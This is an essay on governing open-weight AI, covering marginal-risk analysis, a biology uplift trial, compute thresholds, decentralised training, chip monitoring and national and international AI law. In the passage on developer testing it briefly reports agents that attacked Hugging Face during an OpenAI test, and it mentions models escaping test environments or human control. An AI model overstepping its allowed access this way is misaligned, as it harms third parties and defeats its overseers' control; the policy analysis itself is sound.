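Seger and colleagues suggest that developers could keep some of the benefits of openness by releasing a model in stages, or by giving special access to researchers and independently chosen auditors. These measures would provide much of the outside scrutiny that the "Open Weights" letter calls for. They would be less useful to a company that wants to own its tools, and somebody would still have to decide who counts as a researcher.

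### Finding flaws and fixing copies

The letter compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison holds reasonably well for finding flaws, because more people look, they bring different expertise, and they don't need the developer's permission. However, an engineer can often trace a software fault to particular lines of code, while a model is billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so outsiders can show that it misbehaves without being able to explain why.

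The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A software patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. A repair to a model is often partial, and the developer cannot push it to copies that people have already downloaded. People also have less reason to install it. Faulty software endangers the person running it, who therefore wants the patch, whereas a model's ability to help with a cyberattack endangers somebody else. The update also makes the model less useful to its owner, so an attacker would keep the old version.

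Repairs to other software matter too, since a capable model can search that software for weaknesses. Two experiments with Firefox, an open-source web browser, show how AI can help both defenders and attackers. Working with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. But Mozilla publishes some fixes in Firefox's public code before users receive the update. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

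Closed models can also turn published fixes into attacks. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight. But Anthropic can monitor who uses Mythos for that purpose, while Z.ai can't monitor people who run its GLM-5.3 model privately. Mozilla can address the problem fairly simply by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, but the problem is harder for organisations that update their computers once a quarter.

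### Marginal risk, step by step

These examples show that open models can help attackers, but not how much danger they add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working that out. Applied to biological weapons, they go roughly as follows:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A novice working alone is a different threat from a government laboratory.
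2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Information about dangerous pathogens is already online, and two early studies found that language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of it.
3. List the existing defences. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, for example, and laboratory work is difficult in itself.
4. Measure what the open model adds. This requires a comparison, either with a web search or with a closed model and its safeguards, and the two may give different answers.
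5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, through stricter checks on DNA orders or faster vaccines.
6. State the assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and whether novices will learn to use them better.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. An incomplete analysis can still reach the right conclusion, but it can't show that open models add risk.

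In their own analysis, they found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people could adapt open image generators to depict a particular person and run them on a phone. They found little from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The Firefox results make the second assumption weaker than it was in 2024.

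The framework has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. Comparing each model only with what is already available can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If every new open model makes an attack 10% more likely than the previous one did, no single release looks important, but ten releases make the attack about 2.6 times as likely. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline.

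*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools. It warns that one comparison at release isn't enough, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous, and proposes predefined triggers for retesting.

### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, one study provides unusually good evidence for the fourth step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

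| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI therefore did not help participants complete the core tasks, but it may have helped them with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though the researchers could not rule out chance for any of them in the full sample. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

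The headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Only nine people completed the core tasks, whereas the researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 19% of one group and 40% of the other would. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It also tested novices, who often couldn't tell when a model was wrong, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the trial easier than reality in that respect.

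The trial used models from mid-2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. This finding is a reason to repeat the trial with newer models, but it can't replace a new trial, because the first one showed that good answers on a test don't necessarily lead to good work in the laboratory.

The participants used closed models, but the result is relevant to open ones. A closed model without its filters resembles an open model whose user has removed the safeguards, and open models have since reached similar general capability. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-5, which participants could use for about the last two weeks of the trial, scored 150.0. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, so the match is only approximate.

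### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the gap by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open ones.

| What the test measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
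| Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's simulated network had about 20 computers and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours to break into. It had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The threat also depends on the price of an attack. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two.

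It isn't clear that the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Closed models made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

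A lag of a few months limits what lawmakers can achieve by restricting only the leading closed developers. On the four-month figure, if those developers stopped for a year, open developers who kept up their pace would draw level after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. If open developers depend on copying the leaders and slowed to half their pace, they would draw level after eight months and finish two months ahead. In both cases, the world's most capable models would be open ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

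A compute threshold set for the leading models could miss less advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation needed to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Similarly, The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework covers certain closed frontier models but not open ones.

The Next Web argues that restricting one kind of model removes an ability only from people who follow the rules, and notes that Anthropic made this case in June and the "Open Weights" signatories made it in July. The argument is strongest when an unrestricted model can already do the same thing. When the restricted model is ahead, the restriction keeps the ability from attackers for a while, and AISI treats that period as time for defenders to prepare. Four to seven months is long enough to fix many software flaws if defenders have the best closed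 models during that time, but much too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine in the usual way.

### Washington's quarrel over Chinese models

The dispute became urgent on July 16, 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were alarmed, and officials in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). The "Open Weights" letter, published eight days later, did not mention China or Moonshot.

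Part of the dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model. Forkast, a trade publication, says the Commerce Department was investigating whether the allegedly copied model was Anthropic's Fable. The letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique and asks for targeted laws against its unlawful use. Amodei says he agrees, but he also wants the government to stop industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks helps China stay within a few months of the United States. If he is right, enforcement could increase China's lag without restricting open models themselves.

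By late July, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed it, arguing that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, so a ban would protect his own industry from competition without stopping attackers. He also thinks the most dangerous Chinese model may be one that its developer gives only to the army. A ban might reduce American companies' dependence on a rival country's technology, but it would do very little to prevent misuse.

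He would instead require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The rule's effect on each kind would depend on what the testers examine. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its safeguards hold. For an open model, the realistic test is what it can do after somebody has removed its safeguards, and Seger and colleagues recommend testing for this. Under such a rule, some open models would fail where equally capable closed models passed. Lawmakers would in effect have banned the open release of the most dangerous models, which is a much narrower ban than the one the letter's signatories feared. Howard would object that it leaves those models in very few hands.

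American law also can't require tests of a model that a company releases from Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would need China's cooperation, and thinks cooperation is possible on biological weapons because they threaten China too. One Chinese developer, Z.ai, has set a small precedent for restraint. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security companies examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws, but Epoch AI later used the same model to attack Firefox.

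The United States also has a diplomatic reason to hesitate before discouraging American open models. On July 17 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony" of cooperation, and he offered 5,000 training places to developing countries. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create an AI organisation based in the city. If the United States discouraged its own open models, more of those countries might build on Chinese ones.

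### Buterin's third course

Much of this argument assumes that the balance between attackers and defenders is fixed. Amodei expects biology to favour the attacker, since a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence takes years. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change that balance. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people and taking more care with those that mainly help attackers. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration.

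His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, more secure software, and tools that help the public judge claims online. Clean air is one of the best, because filters work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. It also prevents ordinary colds and flu, so the money is not wasted even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon. Installing a filter requires no licence, and advocates of both openness and central control could support it.

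Open models are only months behind closed ones, which leaves little time to build defences. A software company can ship a patch in days, but refitting a country's schools and hospitals with air filters takes many years. Some defensive tools also help attackers, as the Firefox experiments show, and air filters would do little about an AI system that had escaped human control.

Buterin took that last danger seriously enough to add a form of central control. In a January 2025 essay, he preferred to start with legal liability but also considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need permission every week from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the people who controlled it could not shut down one company and spare its rivals.

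## Should the law govern how models are built or how they are used?

Buterin's emergency brake would act on chips, so it would slow the training of new models whatever people meant to do with them. The law usually leaves general-purpose tools alone and punishes whoever does harm with them. For AI, lawmakers could place duties on developers before release, such as testing a model and guarding its weights, or on the hospital, bank or individual that uses the model. Duties on developers would require an authority that understands frontier models, while existing courts and regulators could enforce many duties on users. Advocates of openness therefore tend to prefer duties on users.

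### Howard's case for regulating use

Howard describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. It has no effect on the world until somebody connects it to a system that can act, so he concludes that developing a model can't be harmful. He points out that the law already works this way for computers, pens and paper. A blackmailer is liable for a threatening email, but the computer's maker is not, unless the maker was negligent or contributed directly.

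He would regulate risky applications such as medicine, where the law can hold the people closest to the harm responsible. He would also make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and in some cases require safety checks first. He would protect the infrastructure itself, including chemical laboratories and benchtop DNA printers. He admits that securing every such printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

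Regulating use suits most everyday harms. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a hospital will use it to draft letters or to choose drug doses, but the hospital does. A rule about drug doses also stays relevant when developers change how they build models. Secure DNA printers would also stop attackers who never use AI.

### When the developer is the user

Howard's conclusion was easier to defend in 2023, when testing a model mostly meant reading its answers. Developers now test agents by letting them act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of OpenAI's own tests, not acting on a customer's request. Howard's premise that models do harm only when used still holds literally, because OpenAI was using the agents when they did harm. But development now involves a lot of use, so it no longer follows that development is harmless.

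Lawmakers could repair a use-based law by counting a developer's own tests and internal work as use. A regulator would then have to know what happens inside the laboratory, which would bring back much of the oversight Howard wanted to avoid.

Punishment may come too late to prevent other harms. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can plan an attack without the developer seeing it, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter an attacker who expects to die. Rules for users also can't stop thieves from copying weights off a developer's computers. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for thorough testing before release. Howard calls this argument a non sequitur because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe. But a test can show that a developer should delay a release, restrict access or warn the makers of vulnerable software.

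### Choosing which developers to cover

A law on how models are built has to specify which developers it covers. Dangerous abilities are often discovered too late to be the criterion, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours using the amount of training computation, which a developer knows roughly before training starts. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high compute threshold exempts almost everyone else.

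*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

The filter also gets worse over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the capability will need *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of *g* ranging from 3 to 60. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. The table applies the formula to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

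| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the slowest rate, a newcomer could build a model with that capability in three years using less than 4% of the computation needed for the FRONTIER Act to apply.

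Developers can also get round a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that no existing threshold counts the computation used to run a model after training, although a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another loophole, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a marketable model below the threshold. Lawmakers could close this loophole by applying the duties to the teacher model even if it stays inside the company.

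### Why a fixed threshold can still work for a while

When training gets cheaper, existing abilities spread to smaller developers, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The biggest spenders also get more from their larger budgets (the performance effect), so they tend to reach new abilities first, in training runs large enough for a threshold to cover.

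Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, and the regulatory threshold is 10²⁶. Nobody else can train such a model below the threshold until training efficiency has improved tenfold. That takes about 25 months if efficiency triples each year, 15 months if it improves sixfold each year, and 7 months if it improves sixtyfold. In the meantime, a regulator can find out about the ability and defenders can prepare for its spread. But the delay ends at once if the leading developer publishes the weights. If the ability comes from a new method that needs little compute, even the first developer may never cross the threshold.

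When the delay is over, the regulator could lower the threshold to keep covering the old danger, but this would bring in more and more small developers. It could instead raise the threshold to keep the burden on frontier companies, but everyone else could then build models that were considered dangerous a few years earlier. Ansari reports that some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That would reduce the cost of compliance, but it wouldn't help with dangerous models that have become cheap to train.

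### Would limits require watching personal computers?

Howard considers limits on training impossible to enforce, because people all over the world can link their computers to train a model together, and gamers already own suitable chips. Enforcement would require monitoring everyone's personal computer. Even Yo Shavit, who designed a scheme for verifying training through chips, called such monitoring "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

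The main obstacle to training a large model across many home computers is slow internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the simplest way of sharing the work would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters). Engineers have largely overcome this by letting each computer work alone for many steps before it exchanges heavily compressed updates with the others.

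Two projects show how far the technique has come. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 machines. Most had consumer graphics chips, and their owners could join or leave at any time. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model more than eight times as large, which did about as well on standard tests as the largest version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. But they expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, data-centre chips that very few gamers own.

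Researchers estimate a model's training computation by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it learns from, and then by six. The last row of the table is hypothetical. It shows how much computation the computers in Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done in 100 days at their peak.

| Training run | Computers | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
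|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/3,900 |
| Covenant-72B | Groups of at least eight data-centre chips | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |
| Folding@home's peak network | Volunteers' computers | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/5 |

Agora would need about 1.3 million similar machines to reach 10²⁶ operations in 40 days, and more in practice because larger networks are less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 computers or data centres might need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. It expects volunteer projects to keep growing quickly but not to catch up with the frontier this decade. For now, a government can limit the largest training runs without inspecting private homes.

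Howard's argument is stronger if the aim is to suppress a dangerous ability permanently. Volunteers would only have to reach the level at which models become dangerous, not the frontier. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would be within reach of a project the size of Covenant-72B in three years. Barnett would restrict research that makes training more efficient, to postpone the day when one consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Many people who would accept inspections of data centres would reject that.

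The law has some reach over volunteer networks too. Avraham and colleagues used a central gatekeeper program to admit machines to the Agora run, and Lidin and colleagues had participants exchange updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. A court could order the gatekeeper's operators or Cloudflare to stop providing these services, though determined organisers would look for replacements.

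### What chips can reveal

Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a few factories make almost all the best chips. Governments can therefore concentrate on those factories and data centres. This could change because China is investing heavily in making its own chips. The assessments Ansari collects disagree about how far behind China is. Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware.

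| Method | What it could do | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records, electricity use and site inspections | Indicate that a large training run is under way | Usable now |
| Location checks by response time | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | Measure how much computation a run used | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Stop unauthorised work | Needs research |

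In a location check, a server in a known place sends a coded question to a chip and times the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nobody uses the method to enforce export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think governments could introduce it within about a year. It would help catch smugglers but wouldn't show what a chip is doing.

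Inspectors can learn more by visiting, though visits are expensive and people can stage them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say the men smuggled chips to China and replaced the missing servers with dummies with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

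Buterin's emergency brake would need off-switches or something like them. Ansari cites one estimate that similar chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Many countries would also object to giving chip-producing states, above all the United States, the power to switch off their computers.

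Controlling the use of a dangerous model would be harder still. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the weights of a dangerous model got out, a government would have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere to control its use. For the most dangerous models, regulating use could therefore require more surveillance than regulating development, the opposite of what Howard expects.

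Howard also says the compliance he thinks licensing requires would mean bombing data centres. He is referring to Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. A country enforcing its own law wouldn't need to, since it could fine the company or cut off its electricity. Force becomes an issue when another state refuses to take part, and Barnett still includes the threat of force as one way to deal with a few such states. Yudkowsky's proposal is consistent if one believes the data centre would otherwise kill everyone. But a government that was wrong about the danger might start a nuclear war to stop a harmless model, so the proposal requires far more certainty than anyone has.

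### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, and they don't think governments should try. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which are "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. That transformation took decades because companies had to invent useful products and people had to change how they worked.

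In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose non-proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy for attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. They also think the policy would create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, and their recommendations include better defences for critical systems, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

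Fraudulent email is one of their examples. A model that writes a persuasive message often has too little information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference may lie in a link that somebody adds later. An email filter can check the link, so they would put the main defence there, where it works regardless of who wrote the message or which model was used.

Critics answer that AI may not stay normal. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, argues that people are already adopting AI faster than the essay suggests, and that AI could speed up its own development. A laboratory can use AI to build the next model without waiting for hospitals and schools to adopt AI. Some defences, such as Buterin's air filters, would also take too long to install.

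Resilience and non-proliferation may also work better together than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Pilz and colleagues argue that defensive measures depend on how long a harmful ability takes to spread, so even limits that eventually fail can help if people use the extra time to prepare defences. Narayanan and Kapoor later found some common ground with forecasters from the AI Futures Project in a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk. Both groups agreed that transparency, audits and government expertise are worthwhile, and that much stronger AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

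### California's bill and Europe's law

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would mostly have regulated how models are developed. The EU AI Act, which came into force that August, regulates both models and their uses.

| | SB 1047 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
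| Duties on developers | A safety plan, security and a means of shutdown before training; yearly outside audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most powerful |
| Rules for businesses that use AI | None | Bans on uses such as social scoring, and controls on high-risk uses such as hiring |
| Penalties | Lawsuits by the state's attorney general | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses and 3% for breaches by developers of general-purpose models |

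In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or for important decisions.

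Compute thresholds become less useful over time, which supports Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027 but not remove the $100 million minimum training cost, so the agency could not have extended the law to dangerous models that cost less to train. His objection that the bill ignored the settings in which models are used is less convincing. SB 1047 was about disasters such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The people who plan such attacks don't work in a regulated setting, so a rule for hospitals and banks wouldn't affect them. The following year Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that still applies to frontier developers.

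The EU AI Act partly addresses Newsom's worry about smaller models, because the European Commission can place the extra duties on a model below the compute threshold if it is powerful enough. But the EU relies on developers to report their own figures and, according to Ansari, has no independent technical means of checking them.

The Act has not been enforced long enough to show whether it works. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers only in August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to follow the rules, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

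The rules for high-risk uses have moved more slowly. They were mostly due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This was partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Regulating uses is not necessarily easier than regulating models, because somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough in hiring, education or medicine.

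The Act also has a gap where Howard's distinction is weakest. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that kept its most capable model for its own research might therefore have few duties under the Act, even if that model could escape its test environment and attack other people's computers.

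## Should one authority make the rules, or many?

The EU wrote one AI law for 27 countries. In the United States, Congress has passed nothing comparable, so California, New York and Illinois have written their own frontier safety laws. No international body has power over frontier developers. Governments have faced the same choice between one authority and many in trade, health and the environment, and the results offer some guidance for AI.

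### What older regimes suggest

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used that history to ask whether the world needs a single AI organisation. They found that centralisation tends to bring political power and efficiency, but that central institutions are often slow, brittle and hard to join if their terms are strict. Centralisation could help or hinder policy coordination, and could make countries more or less likely to shop around for a friendly forum.

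The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much political power that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent central authority. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No institution could settle the conflict between ozone policy and climate policy, and governments didn't agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

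One body is also cheaper to run and to attend. There are hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, and poorer countries struggle to keep up, a problem lawyers call "treaty congestion". Separate AI bodies would also compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

But central institutions take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. If talks of that length had begun in May 2019, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-3, they would end in December 2026.

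Centralised bodies can be hard to change once they are built. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rulemaking in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many bodies only partly protects against this, because rich companies are better able than small charities to send people to every meeting.

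Strict rules also keep countries out. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. A central AI body would face the same choice between strict rules for a few members and weak rules for nearly everyone.

When several bodies cover the same subject, countries can pick the one that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also switched forums, because official talks were going slowly, and the new forum produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons.

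A central body can stop institutions from contradicting one another, as the WTO has largely done in trade. But the WTO grew out of many separate trade treaties, so scattered agreements can eventually lead to a central body, though in trade this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than whether there is one. Such a body could help if designed well, but might otherwise block better efforts and prove "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies make conflicting rules, coordinate with each other, and fill gaps unprompted. They also warn that the main obstacle may be rivalry between powerful states, which no institutional design removes.

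The paper's own best example, the WTO, supports that warning. The WTO's power had always depended on American support. In December 2019, two months before the paper was presented, its appeals court stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

### International AI bodies since 2020

Later proposals mostly divide the work by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards, one to widen access to the technology and one to carry out safety research. Governments could centralise the science, where they give up little by agreeing, without centralising the power to stop a model.

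In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) address the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would withhold inputs such as advanced chips from those countries, so a country would lose trade by staying out. Aviation and shipping regulators already use milder versions of this pressure. It would work well against a small country but less well against China, which is a huge market and makes its own chips.

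Governments have so far chosen broad agreements over strict ones. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not an agency with enforcement powers. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue the following year. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding. But it exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies, and these are the two areas where frontier AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

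The record is mixed on Cihon and colleagues' three tests. There is some coordination, since the Franco-Canadian AI panel that the United States vetoed at the G7 in 2019 survived in another form and merged into the OECD's work in 2024. Governments also have more room for forum shopping, because 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to create another venue, an organisation in Shanghai. The largest gap is that there is still no international body responsible for checking what frontier developers do. A central authority might fill that gap, but it would restrain the states with the most power to create it.

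### Why each side prefers the government it does

In the United States, many people who want light regulation argue for one national rule, while many who want strict regulation defend the states' power to make their own. This is because states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress hasn't, so a national rule that overrides state laws without replacing them is a form of deregulation.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump pursued the moratorium's aim in December 2025 through Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, Broadband Breakfast reports. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that federal law already overrides statutes such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it.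 The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled on it. Broadband Breakfast quotes the Center's criticism that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Evidently, a legal theory can weaken state law even if no court has accepted it, although Colorado had already postponed its Act once and might have rewritten it without the lawsuits.

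The White House also argues on principle that states shouldn't regulate AI development. Its March 2026 framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument has some merit, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules affect people in Ohio who can't vote in California. This is a good reason for Congress to write a rule, but it does little to justify stopping the states while there is no federal rule.

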